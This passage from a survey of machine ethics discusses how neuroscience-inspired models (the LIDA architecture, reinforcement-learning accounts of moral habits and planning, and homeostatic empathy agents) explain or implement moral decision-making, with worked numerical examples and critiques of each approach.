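Some made-up numbers show how the argument might end. Suppose an idea needs an activation of at least 4 to beat the agent's other concerns, and loses 2 each time it wins. The proposal starts at 10 and the objection at 7. They take turns winning, the proposal at 10, 8 and 6, and the objection at 7 and 5. The objection has now fallen to 3, so it can't return. The timer runs out and the agent copies the program. If the objection had started at 13, it would have outlasted the proposal and the agent would have given up the idea.

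LIDA therefore selects the stronger idea, whether or not it is the better reason. An objection in LIDA weakens every time it comes to mind, whereas a nurse doesn't think confidentiality matters less because she has already thought of it twice. Wallach and colleagues recognise part of this problem in their 2011 paper. They concede that such a process could be a mere battle of urges, and say that it counts as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons. They also call LIDA "morally neutral", since an agent built on it may act on strong impulses without considering other people's needs.

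The model better explains how rules become habits. If the agent often applies the rule against unlicensed copying, it may form a new node for that rule, with links to negative feelings. The next time the agent has an opportunity to copy, the node becomes active during recognition and prevents the proposal to copy from arising. This seems realistic, since honest people seldom have to talk themselves out of stealing.

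LIDA could also plan by trying out actions in its workspace. An architect who wants to save as many trees as possible can imagine several positions for a house and see which objections each one prompts. After acting, the agent compares the result with what it expected, and any difference affects what it does next time. This improves the agent's morals only if its expectations already include moral outcomes. Someone who expects to get away with copying Photoshop, and does, finds no difference to learn from.

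### How much comes from the brain

Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) anticipate that neuroscientists may say LIDA "does not capture the full complexity of the human neural architecture". Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) say more bluntly in *LIDA* that "LIDA is not intended to model brains." In Marr's terms, LIDA mostly describes algorithms.

In the 2014 paper, Franklin and colleagues suggest which brain areas might carry out each module's function. The hippocampus would hold recent events and the basal ganglia would choose actions, while deliberation would involve the ventromedial and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, among other areas. They call these matches tentative and say that they do not yet have data to support them. By then, a rival model called ACT-R had successfully predicted fMRI activity in people doing algebra.

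Franklin's group used brain measurements most directly to set LIDA's timing. They gave the program's visual detectors about 30 milliseconds to run, based on delays that others had measured in the visual cortex. They then tested an agent that had to press a button when a light turned green. It averaged 283 milliseconds over 30 runs, compared with about 200 for adults. The group thinks people are faster because they anticipate the light. Another agent had to respond to a target after a cue appeared. Like human volunteers, it was 20 milliseconds faster when the cue and the target were on the same side.

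These did test LIDA, but they have little to do with morality. If every cycle took three seconds instead of 0.3, the same ideas could compete in the same order and the agent would reach the same decision about Photoshop, only later. Timing would change the outcome only if the agent faced a deadline.

The parts that matter more for moral decisions had less support from neuroscience, and most of them were not running:

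| Part of the model | Main basis | State in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the cycle | Brain measurements and reaction times | Working |
| Competition and broadcast | Baars's psychological theory, with later support from brain studies | Working in simplified form |
| Memory for events | Psychology of memory and a mathematical model | Working |
| Feelings as motives | Psychology, with some neuroscience | Not built |
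| Deliberation by proposal and objection | James's psychology of 1890 | Built in IDA but not in LIDA |
| Attention to moral considerations | None proposed | Not designed |

LIDA also had no language in 2014, so it could not have understood the patient's remark or held the argument about Photoshop in words. In their 2010 paper, Wallach, Franklin and Allen acknowledged that LIDA was "only partially implemented", that it had no way to represent other people's beliefs and intentions, and that nobody knew whether it would scale up to complicated situations.

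Still, LIDA is more specific than dual-process theory, because it describes how the contest proceeds and when it stops. That makes it easier to test, at least in principle. If researchers switched off LIDA's feeling nodes, the agent should still be able to retrieve moral rules but should often fail to apply them, like the patients with ventromedial damage. Any other result would count against LIDA's account of feelings. Franklin's group couldn't have run this test in 2014, because the program didn't yet include feelings.

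### A function for consciousness

In 2011, Wallach and colleagues argued that consciousness has a function in most moral decisions, and perhaps all. They meant *functional* consciousness, in which information is conscious if it wins the competition and is broadcast to the whole system, whether or not the system experiences anything. The broadcast gives the processes that select actions the information they need, and deliberation consists of many broadcasts in a row. Wallach and colleagues concluded that building moral machines and building conscious machines are projects "joined at the hip".

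Wallach had also suggested why consciousness and moral decision-making might have evolved together. Suppose an animal sees a predator that is too far away to make it flee at once. If it keeps paying attention, it may notice that the predator has just eaten, and go back to feeding its young. On this view, consciousness helps an animal weigh what matters when neither instinct nor habit determines what it does. The idea is plausible but speculative, and the paper uses "moral" very broadly when it calls the animal's choice a moral decision.

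One objection is that people seem to make most moral judgements unconsciously. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that quick emotional intuitions usually determine our verdicts. Wallach and colleagues can accept this, because they distinguish between being conscious of information and consciously choosing. A driver on a familiar route reads a street sign consciously but turns left without thinking about it. A nurse may be conscious of her patient's frightened face and respond to it before deliberating. This answers the objection but makes the claim more modest, since consciousness now only supplies information to a process that chooses unconsciously.

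A harder problem is that the claim follows almost automatically from LIDA's design. Apart from ingrained habits and emergency reactions, a LIDA agent can't act without a broadcast, and "conscious" here just means "broadcast". LIDA therefore illustrates the claim without providing evidence for it. Evidence would come from comparing how otherwise similar machines with and without a global workspace handle the same moral problems. Wallach and colleagues say that machines without consciousness can make many moral decisions by applying rules. They think consciousness becomes important in complex surroundings, where an agent must also recognise that a moral question has arisen.

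Language models make the claim harder to assess. They give moral verdicts on complex cases, although their developers did not set out to build a global workspace. Either moral judgement doesn't need one, or training has produced something similar. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a causal test for whether a language model really computes with a global workspace. It cites earlier research according to which the representations that a model can put into words form such a workspace. If that is right, the 2011 claim may apply to language models, which Wallach, Franklin and Allen did not have in mind.

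None of this shows that functional consciousness is enough for moral agency. The philosopher Steve Torrance argues that only living organisms can really be conscious, and that a machine without feelings would lack the empathy a moral agent needs. Wallach and colleagues reply that many moral problems don't call for empathy, but concede that if Torrance is right, silicon machines will only ever be able to deduce what others feel.

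### Does naming brain areas change the program?

A later model aims to stay closer to the brain. In *Autonomous Agents and Ethical Decision-Making* (2016), Cervantes, Rodríguez and colleagues say their model attempts to emulate neural mechanisms involved in ethical decisions. They cite Greene's 2004 brain-scanning study and nine papers with "orbitofrontal" in the title, many of which concern the orbitofrontal cortex's role in representing rewards.

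Their program assesses each option using the agent's preferences, good and bad past experiences, ethical rules and current emotional state, then combines the results into a single signal. In one test case, a driver has to decide whether to stop for a pedestrian.

The program relies on *fuzzy rules*, whose conditions can be partly true. In an invented example of such a rule, stopping is a good option if the pedestrian is near and the driver is not in a hurry. The pedestrian might count as near to degree 0.7, and the driver as unhurried to degree 0.4. A common method takes the lower number, so the rule supports stopping to degree 0.4. Cervantes and colleagues also supplied a list of norms and the agent's past experiences of stopping and of driving on.

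Fuzzy rules are a standard engineering technique, and neurons do not contain them. If a program that used such rules to control a car had a part called "orbitofrontal cortex", a programmer could rename that part "scorer" without changing which pedestrians the car stops for.

Neuroscience could still have influenced the designers earlier, when they chose what to build. Some neuroscientists think that the orbitofrontal cortex helps to put different kinds of reward on a common scale. A designer who agreed might combine everything into one score instead of using a ranked list of duties. This choice matters morally because, with a single score, a driver in enough of a hurry might not stop for the pedestrian, whereas hurry could never justify driving on if giving way ranked above saving time. But a designer could also get the idea of a single score from economists, who were combining different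 goods into one measure of value long before anyone could scan a brain. To show that the neural detail mattered, Cervantes and colleagues would need a case in which it made the program decide better, or more like a person, than a simpler scoring program would.

### What became of the models

By 2015, Franklin had scaled down his ambitions. In *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture*, Madl and Franklin (2015) say that LIDA and most models like it are still far from an adequate basis for human-like ethics. They propose starting with a robot with a limited job. Their example is Care-O-Bot, which can fetch and carry for elderly or disabled people and could in principle call for help in an emergency or help them stand up.

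Madl and Franklin would restrict the robot in several ways. Engineers could limit its strength and speed and leave out actions it doesn't need, such as a full swing of its arm. A negative emotional response could block a harmful action, and rules specific to the robot's job could guide its deliberation. They also consider having the robot test its own rules, for instance against Kant's requirement that everyone could act on them, but think this would take too much computing power. They would develop the system gradually, using a software engineering method in which programmers write tests and then improve the program until it passes them.

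Much of the safety in this plan doesn't depend on LIDA. A weak arm can't do much damage, whether or not its software resembles a mind.

In another chapter of the same book, Tufiş and Ganascia describe a working program that handles a dilemma without a detailed model of human cognition. LIDA's argument about Photoshop, by contrast, was only described, not implemented. The dilemma comes from a short story by the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a household robot is forbidden to love a baby, but the baby is ill and will probably not eat without affection. The program represents the robot's beliefs, desires and intentions, finds sets of actions that don't conflict, and compares their consequences. It chooses to break the prohibition and simulate love. Tufiş and Ganascia had specified in advance that leaving the baby unloved was worse, so the program did not have to work that out.

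Franklin, Madl and colleagues, in *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, count about seventy-five papers on LIDA over more than a decade. More recently, engineers have borrowed parts of the design for agents based on language models. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) has several monitors compete to broadcast a signal, an idea it traces to Baars and LIDA but presents as an engineering pattern, not a model of the mind. It also mentions a language-model agent inspired by LIDA and a system that uses workspace theory to simulate speed dating and hiring. The language models that argue with one another in Kim and Ahn's moral adviser also resemble James's proposers and objectors.

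The model by Cervantes and colleagues seems to have had less influence on later work. Writers on machine ethics still mentioned it in 2025, but as a forerunner of systems such as Delphi, which learned to predict people's moral judgements from examples.

The idea of a hybrid has lasted better than either model. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns from rewards but also has an explicit theory of its moral reasons, including which obligation takes priority when two conflict. Some developers of language models combine learning from vast amounts of text with training on written principles. This is roughly the mixture of learning and rules that Wallach and Allen recommended, but the developers did not first build a model of the human mind.

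## Reinforcement learning: moral habits and moral planning as two algorithms

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett each argued that a few methods of learning from reward could explain why people will divert a trolley but won't push a man in front of it. Each method is simple enough to write in a few lines of code, whereas LIDA was an attempt to model a whole mind. The methods are algorithms from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards and penalties that follow them. Cushman and Crockett used them to specify what the two processes in dual-process theory compute, which the theory had left open.

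### Prediction errors and dopamine

An agent that learns this way keeps an estimate of how good each action is. When it acts, it compares the reward it gets with the estimate. The difference is the *reward prediction error*, and the agent moves its estimate by a fraction of that error:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value)

The fraction *α* is called the *learning rate*. If the agent expected 1.3 and received 2.0, the error is 0.7, and a learning rate of 0.3 raises the estimate to 1.51. The agent doesn't need to remember its past rewards, because the estimate is a running average in which recent rewards count most.

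Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. In 1988, the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a way to learn from delayed rewards, called *temporal difference learning*, which treats reaching a promising position as a kind of reward. In a maze, the last step before the exit gains value first. The step before that then gains value because it leads to a valuable step, and so on back to the entrance.

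In the 1990s neuroscientists found a very similar pattern in monkeys. They showed the monkeys a cue and then gave them juice, while recording from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the neurons fired at the cue and stopped responding to the juice, which was no longer a surprise. The neurons seemed to signal the prediction error, not the reward.

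### Habits and plans

A *model-free* agent learns a value for each action in each situation from past results and picks the action with the highest value, without representing why that action is good. A *model-based* agent learns what its actions lead to and works out their value from their likely consequences. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, give the example of a blocked road on the way home. A model-based traveller can replan at once, but a model-free one has to try the other routes to find out how good they are.

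Rats seem to use both methods. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it is full, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat still presses, because pressing has acquired a value of its own, but under others it leaves the lever alone, as a planner would. A nurse who has learned never to discuss patients with their relatives may similarly hesitate when a patient has just asked her to ring his wife.

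Planning works better in new situations, but the number of possible futures to consider grows very quickly, whereas looking up a stored value takes almost no computation.

### Why people flip the switch and don't push

On Cushman's account, children learn not to push people much as James Blair thought they learn not to hit. Pushing therefore has a negative stored value, while flipping a switch has a stored value near zero because it seldom hurts anyone. Planning favours both acts if the planner cares mainly about how many people live.

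Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the value of pushing starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and a child receives a penalty of −10 on each of three occasions:

0 + 0.2 × (−10 − 0) = −2

−2 + 0.2 × (−10 + 2) = −3.6

−3.6 + 0.2 × (−10 + 3.6) = −4.88

Each penalty changes the value less than the one before, because it is less of a surprise. On the footbridge, planning gives pushing a value of +4, for five people saved and one lost. If *w* is the weight on planning and 1 − *w* the weight on habit, the total favours pushing when

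4*w* − 4.88(1 − *w*) > 0,

which means when *w* is above about 0.55. The switch has a stored value of 0, so its total is 4*w*, and the agent flips it however little weight it gives to planning. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would therefore flip the switch and refuse to push, as most people do.

The brain studies left open how a brain arrives at the strength of its aversion to an act. Reinforcement learning offers an answer, in which the aversion is a stored value built up from past penalties.

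One process attaches value to acts and the other to outcomes, but both need information and motivation, so Cushman thought "emotion versus reason" was a poor description of the conflict. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move anybody to save five people unless they care about those people. And an aversion to pushing can't start until the brain has recognized the proposed act as a push.

Some evidence suggests that people are averse to certain acts in themselves. When volunteers fired a fake gun or hit a plastic doll against a table, their blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress, more than when they watched someone else do it, even though they knew that nobody would be hurt. In other studies, people who said they would be upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrifices in trolley-type dilemmas, even when two years separated the two sets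 of questions. How upset they said they would be to see a footballer break his leg was a much weaker predictor of their answers to the dilemmas. These results fit Cushman's distinction, though they don't show that people acquired the aversion through reward and punishment.

People also object separately to using the man on the footbridge as a means of stopping the trolley. Cushman suggests that choosing a step in a plan is a kind of action with a stored value. Plans that include the step "harm a person" have usually gone badly, unlike plans that include "divert a train". This explanation does not easily account for the looped track, where the plan also depends on hitting someone but most people still approve of it.

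### Crockett's third system

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a *Pavlovian* system, a set of fixed reflexes to approach good things and hold back from bad ones. A person can learn to be alarmed by new things, but the tendency to freeze when alarmed stays the same. Each of the three systems in effect contributes to a total, which a formula turns into a probability of acting. An agent that somewhat disfavours pushing will therefore still push sometimes. With a planning weight of 0.45, the habit and planning values above add up to −0.88, and a common version of the formula makes the agent push about 29 per cent of the time.

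Crockett uses the reflexes to explain why it matters to people whether a death is a means or a side effect. People tend to abandon a train of thought when it reaches something horrible, which researchers call *pruning*. Suppose saving five people is worth +5 and one death is worth −1. In the ordinary side-track case, the death and the rescue lie on separate branches of the planner's thinking. Pruning the death leaves +5 instead of +4, so flipping the switch looks better than it is. In another version, the switch opens a trapdoor that drops the man in front of the trolley. The rescue lies beyond the death on the same branch, so pruning removes both and leaves 0. Crockett thinks pruning reduces the weight of these outcomes without necessarily removing them, but the effect is in the same direction.

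Crockett also draws more directly on neuroscience. Raising people's serotonin, a chemical linked to reflexes of this kind, makes them less willing to endorse sacrifices. Stress, which shifts control from planning to habit, has the same effect. The medial prefrontal cortex seems to combine habit values with planning values. Damage there could prevent the stored aversion from influencing the judgment, which would explain why patients with this damage approve of more sacrifices. The account fits these findings, but they are a weak test of it because they were already known when Crockett wrote.

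### Measuring the weight

Researchers estimate how much a person relies on each method with a *two-step task*. The person chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a different place. In about 30 per cent of trials, chance sends the person to the other option's usual place instead. Suppose this happens and the person gets a reward. A model-free learner repeats the choice because a reward followed it, whereas a planner switches because the other option is more likely to lead back to the place with the reward.

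Lockwood and colleagues scanned people's brains while they did a task like this to avoid electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. In the 36 people analysed, the average weight on planning was 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. The difference arose mostly because people tended to drop a choice after it had hurt the stranger, even if the shock was due to bad luck. Activity in the thalamus and caudate, two structures deep in the brain, also differed between habit learning for oneself and habit learning for others.

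The choices in that task were between pictures, with no moral reason to prefer either one. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (2025), Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues made the first choice a moral dilemma. A runaway wagon carrying pathogens can go towards a reservoir, where it may infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2 per cent of them, or onto a closed track, where it may kill a colleague. An unreliable computer sends the wagon the wrong way 30 per cent of the time.

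Each of 130 people made 125 of these decisions. When the computer had obeyed them, they repeated their choice about 90 per cent of the time after a good outcome and 87 per cent after a bad one. When it had made an error, the outcome made no difference. Pure habit would have produced the same gap in both cases, and pure planning would have reversed it after an error, so people seem to have mixed the two. The average weight on planning was 45 per cent. (This figure can't be compared with the 0.55 in the trolley example, which depends on made-up penalties.) Tahmasebi and colleagues accept that some participants may have learned which track was safer without learning anything about morality.

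### Learning which method to trust

If habits and plans fail in different situations, an agent would benefit from learning when to rely on each. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2023) proposes a program that learns how much weight to give to following moral rules and how much to cost-benefit reasoning. The program uses the same kind of prediction error as before, but to evaluate these two ways of deciding rather than individual actions.

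Suppose the values the agent assigns to rule-following and cost-benefit reasoning both start at 0, with a learning rate of 0.2. The agent breaks a promise because doing so seems more beneficial than keeping it, and it rates the result at −10. The value of cost-benefit reasoning falls to −2. The agent is then more likely to follow a rule in its next dilemma, even if that dilemma has nothing to do with promises. An agent that learned only about specific acts would become more careful about promises and nothing else.

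The 2023 paper reports that a large online experiment confirmed the model's predictions about people. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) gives the fullest account of this work, covering four experiments with 2,328 people. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas based on real events, such as whether to buy stolen financial records in order to convict tax evaders, and saw how each decision turned out. For half of the participants, cost-benefit choices always ended well and rule-following always ended badly, while for the other half the outcomes were reversed.

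In the first experiment, the share of people making the cost-benefit choice rose from 52 to 68 per cent when such choices ended well, and fell from 56 to 44 per cent when they ended badly. What people learned also affected their answers to questionnaires about sacrificing some people for others. In the second experiment, it also affected how they divided £200 between two medical charities. People for whom cost-benefit reasoning had worked gave an average of £98 to a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, compared with £87 from the others. That difference was barely significant. But in the fourth experiment, people who had learned about strategies showed similar effects about two hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study.

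The model fits one half of the participants much better than the other. In the second experiment, learning about strategies best explained the choices of 89 per cent of people when cost-benefit reasoning led to better outcomes, but only 28 per cent when following rules did. Most of the rest seemed to have learned only whether it was better to act or to do nothing. Maier and colleagues suggest the gap arose because there is one method of weighing costs and benefits but many rules, and the relevant rule changed between dilemmas.

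The 2023 paper suggests that such an architecture could make AI safer, but its experiments tested people and gave them prompt, clear feedback. A nursing machine would seldom get such feedback. If it breaks a patient's confidence and the patient recovers, it may never find out that the patient now hides things from his doctors, and it will learn that breaking confidences works. People have a similar weakness. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Falk Lieder, describes evidence that what people learn from their past actions depends on whose outcomes they pay attention to.

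### Fairness on a grid

In *Moral Gridworlds* (2020), the philosopher Julia Haas proposed using reinforcement learning to build moral abilities from the start. She later led the roadmap for testing moral competence in language models. A *gridworld* is a small simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square and collects rewards. In the one Haas describes in detail, the agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing, as people do in economists' experiments. More broadly, she suggests that researchers can use the principles of reinforcement learning to study human moral thought, then use what they find to design machines.

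An agent that deals fairly on the board might do so only because fairness earns it more reward. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), a group that included Haas, proposed a test for this and applied it to trained agents. They gradually increase the reward an agent must give up to act morally and record when it stops doing so. If an agent shares its winnings when it loses one point by sharing but not when it loses two, it gives sharing little weight. The same test works on people, so researchers can compare people and agents directly without examining the internal workings of either.

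By this test, the agent in the trolley example will push if doing so saves enough people. If pushing would save fifty people instead of five, planning gives it a value of +49, and the agent pushes with any planning weight above about 0.09. Cushman (2015) raises the related question of why, if people's moral decisions are just ordinary decisions about value, morality so often feels like an absolute limit on what we may do.

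### Are moral rules habits?

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, doubts that habit learning can explain judgements that forbid an act whatever its results. Her first objection is that people learn to avoid many things without thinking them wrong. A child who has burned her hand on a stove won't touch it again, but she doesn't condemn people who do. Something outside the algorithm has to turn an aversion into a moral judgement. This seems right, and it matters for machines too, since a low stored value for pushing someone is no different in kind from a low stored value for bumping into walls.

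Ayars also pointed out that little evidence supported one of the theory's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements. The experiments by Maier and colleagues have since shown that such histories change moral choices, although the effect on *judgements* of right and wrong was weaker and less consistent. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports that people learned arbitrary moral rules from feedback within 30 trials and kept applying them after the feedback stopped. But that feedback told them which behaviour was morally correct, so they may have learned only what the experimenters wanted.

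Neither result shows that the learning was habitual. In their second experiment, Maier and colleagues asked people how they would feel about harmless acts that look harmful, such as shooting a prop gun. Experiencing the good or bad outcomes of thirteen decisions had not significantly changed these reactions. It had changed people's estimates of how likely each kind of choice was to end well, which is closer to planning.

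Ayars's last objection is that the theory can explain why intentions matter only by adding assumptions like the one about steps in a plan, and she finds little support for them. Cushman himself had recognized some limits to the theory. He thought the aversion to incest is probably partly innate, and he noted that people often apply rules such as "don't eat pork" by consciously thinking of them. A person can therefore follow a rule without having the habit.

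### Where the penalty comes from

In the trolley example, somebody had to set the penalty for a push at 10, because the algorithm takes the penalty as an input. The verdict can depend on that number. With a penalty of 2, the stored value after three pushes would be only −0.98, and the agent would push the man at any planning weight above about 0.20.

For a child, the penalty is partly the other child's crying, and some engineers try to give machines an equivalent signal by tying their reward to another's bodily state. But the brain's learning signals don't guarantee good morals, since they also appear when people enjoy seeing a rival suffer. A perfect copy of the dopamine system would learn cruelty as efficiently as kindness, depending on what it was rewarded for.

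A machine's designers usually have to choose. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) finds that most methods are purely top-down or purely bottom-up and, like Wallach and Allen, argues for hybrids. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* adds that putting numbers on outcomes tends to build in the view that only consequences matter. Designers aren't strictly committed to that view, since they can also penalize acts themselves, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

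*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and Jahn, 2024) instead proposes a "moral shield" that limits a learning agent to actions consistent with the moral reasons it recognises. Dargasz later built a version and tested it on a simulated robot carrying a parcel across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may be in its way, and others may have fallen into the river. A robot guided by a single reward would weigh pushing someone against delivering late. The shield rules out pushing while someone is in the way, unless the robot has learned that another duty, such as a rescue, comes first. If the robot ignores a drowning person because it doesn't yet count drowning as a reason to act, a "moral judge" corrects it, and the robot adds that reason to the ones it recognises.

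Lockwood and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may also leave harmful actions out of their options by default, which might be why morality feels like a limit on what we can do rather than something to weigh against other considerations. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, use reinforcement learning to distinguish the points at which a social norm could affect a decision. A designer could use these distinctions when deciding whether a norm should change the reward, the stored values or the options.

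None of this settles which norms to use. The moral judge in Dargasz's design has to be right about what counts as a reason, and choosing the judge is an ethical decision. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that people who design moral agents with reinforcement learning have tended to set moral philosophy aside. Neuroscience can't replace moral philosophy, because it describes how a brain learns from penalties, not which acts deserve them.

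### Did anyone need the neurons?

A programmer could have written every agent in this section without knowing that dopamine exists. Computer scientists had worked out temporal difference learning before anyone found signs of it in a monkey's brain, and the distinction between model-free and model-based learning also came from machine learning. Terrence Sejnowski helped to link temporal difference learning to dopamine in 1996. He and Patricia Churchland had argued that findings about the brain are indispensable for choosing between computer models, but here the findings confirmed a choice that engineers had already made. Burr and Keeling and others then brought the idea back into machine ethics, combined with moral psychology.

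The neural evidence was more useful to researchers studying how people decide. It gave Cushman and Crockett good reason to think the two algorithms describe real processes rather than just a convenient way to sort verdicts. Even so, Lockwood and colleagues derived their planning weights from people's choices, not from the scans, and Tahmasebi and colleagues measured theirs without a scanner.

One fact about brain circuitry would change the program. The basal ganglia, deep in the brain, have separate pathways for promoting and inhibiting actions. Cushman infers that habit values attach to doing things and hardly at all to not doing them, which may be part of why people think it worse to poison a man than to withhold the antidote. An ordinary reinforcement learning program assigns a value to doing nothing, as it does to any other action. A builder who wanted a machine to share the human bias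 would have to alter the program. That would probably be a mistake in a nursing machine, since a patient who has secretly stopped taking his heart tablets comes to harm if nobody acts.

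## Artificial agents with a form of empathy

Some researchers want machines to respond to distress much as a child responds to a victim's crying. Another's distress would then act as a penalty in itself, so nobody would have to write a separate penalty for every way of causing it. This would be a form of *affective empathy*, in which another's state changes one's own feelings or bodily state. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing another's state without necessarily sharing it, as when a swindler recognizes that a pensioner is lonely.

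### The psychopathic machine

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 that a machine should be vulnerable to harm. Living things survive by keeping conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within certain limits, a process called *homeostasis*. Damasio thinks feelings arise from this process, so a robot that had to keep its own body within such limits might have something like feelings too.

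In 2023 Man and Damasio wrote *Preventing antisocial robots* with Leonardo Christov-Moore and others. They complained that engineers working on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising emotions and displaying suitable responses. A machine with only these skills would resemble a psychopath, because it would know what people feel but be unmoved. They wanted machines that are themselves vulnerable and are affected by people's suffering. Gonier and Adduci (2023), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, similarly argue that moral decisions require empathy, and that engineers should base their algorithms on how it occurs in the brain.

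The comparison with psychopaths is partly apt, because psychopaths often know the rules yet respond weakly to distress. But a psychopath also wants money, status or excitement, and hurts people to get them. A machine that understands people without being affected by them is dangerous only if harming them would serve one of its goals. Even then, a firm rule might restrain it. The argument therefore shows that something must connect a machine's knowledge of others to its actions, but not that it must be a feeling.

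### Agents that get hungry

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) built simulated agents that must keep an internal energy level in balance. Their *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) added an experiment in which an agent has to work out how its partner is doing.

Each agent has a *drive*, *D*, which measures how far its energy is from the desired level. The agent learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the fall in its drive:

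reward = *β* × (old *D* − new *D*)

The constant *β* only sets the scale. If the drive rises, the reward is negative. Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry agent but worth nothing to a full one.

The first task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, an agent with High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor can eat, which makes its own energy High, or pass the food, which makes the Partner's energy High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

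Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. One had no empathy and knew only its own energy. The *cognitive* Possessor could also observe the Partner's energy. The *affective* Possessor could not observe it, but half of the Partner's drive counted towards its own:

*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner)

The last kind had both forms of empathy.

In this task the drive is about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low, so going from Low to High is worth 2.94 if *β* is 1. Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. Passing the food lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, and an affective Possessor counts half of that, 1.47, as its own gain. Passing also carries a 10 per cent risk that the Possessor becomes Low, an expected loss of 0.29. Over that one step, the Possessor gains about 1.18 by passing and nothing by eating. If both agents are Low, it gains 2.94 by eating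 and only 1.47 by passing, so it feeds itself first.

Without the 0.5 term, passing never gains the Possessor anything, and it makes no difference whether it can see that the Partner is starving.

Over 20 training runs for each kind of Possessor, those with no empathy or only cognitive empathy rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. Affective Possessors kept both agents going for much longer, but because they couldn't see the Partner's energy, they passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. Possessors with both forms of empathy were more selective and passed food more reliably when the Partner was Low.

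The same pattern appeared when the agents had to move around. In one version, the Possessor carried food along a row of five squares to a trapped Partner. In another, both agents roamed a field, and hunger or a rare accident could immobilize either one. Yoshida and Man show a run in which one agent fetches food for its immobile partner, which can then move again. Agents without the coupling did not learn to help in the field, even though they might later need their partner to rescue them, perhaps because each had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps.

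### Reading another's hunger

In these experiments the program gave the Possessor its Partner's true energy level. People have to infer each other's internal states from faces and behaviour, so the agents in the 2025 paper had to make a similar inference.

Each agent now displays an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The Possessor has no initial information about what the numbers mean, but it has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a *decoder* to infer energy from expression. Both agents produce expressions in the same way, so the Possessor can then use its decoder to infer the Partner's energy from the Partner's expression.

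Yoshida and Man also ran agents whose decoders had no training and so gave arbitrary readings. On the row of five squares, both agents survived together for the following average number of steps:

| Possessor's empathy | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive only | 342 | 295 |
| Affective only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Energy in this task falls by 0.003 a step, and the episode ends if it drops to −1. A Partner that starts at 0 and never eats would last about 333 steps, so the cognitive Possessors seem to have given their Partners almost no food, although they could see how hungry the Partners were.

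The affective Possessors did surprisingly well with untrained decoders, though those averages are uncertain by about 800 steps either way. Yoshida and Man do not settle on an explanation. An untrained decoder's output still changes with the Partner's energy, so feeding the Partner may sometimes happen to move that output in the rewarded direction.

The method works because the two agents are built alike. A nursing machine whose only need was to recharge its battery could not learn from its own states what a patient's grey face means.

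### Was the sharing built into the reward?

It is fair to object that Yoshida and Man put sharing into the reward and then found it in the behaviour. Because the reward is the fall in *D*, the affective Possessor's reward works out as

its own reward + 0.5 × the Partner's reward,

where the Partner's reward means the fall in the Partner's drive. "Affective empathy" here means that the Possessor collects half of whatever its Partner gains. A programmer could add that term without having heard of homeostasis. The Possessor's own energy doesn't fall when the Partner starves, either, so the agents share a score more than a bodily state.

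Yoshida and Man acknowledge much of this. Before running the first task, they worked out that a Possessor concerned only with its own energy should always eat, and they conclude that helping requires some motive beyond the agent's own homeostasis. Their results support that conclusion for these tasks and also show that agents can learn to use such a motive efficiently when they have to infer what the partner needs, which was not guaranteed.

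The results give less support to the idea that a machine must be vulnerable itself. If the Possessor had no needs and the same formula counted only the Partner's drive, it would pass food whenever the Partner was Low, and more readily than an agent that also had to feed itself. Having its own energy level did help the Possessor by providing examples of which expression goes with which state, but a designer could supply labelled examples instead.

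A more revealing experiment would let the 0.5 change through learning or simulated evolution. If it rose from zero under some conditions and not others, we would learn something about where concern for others comes from.

### Pain in a spiking network

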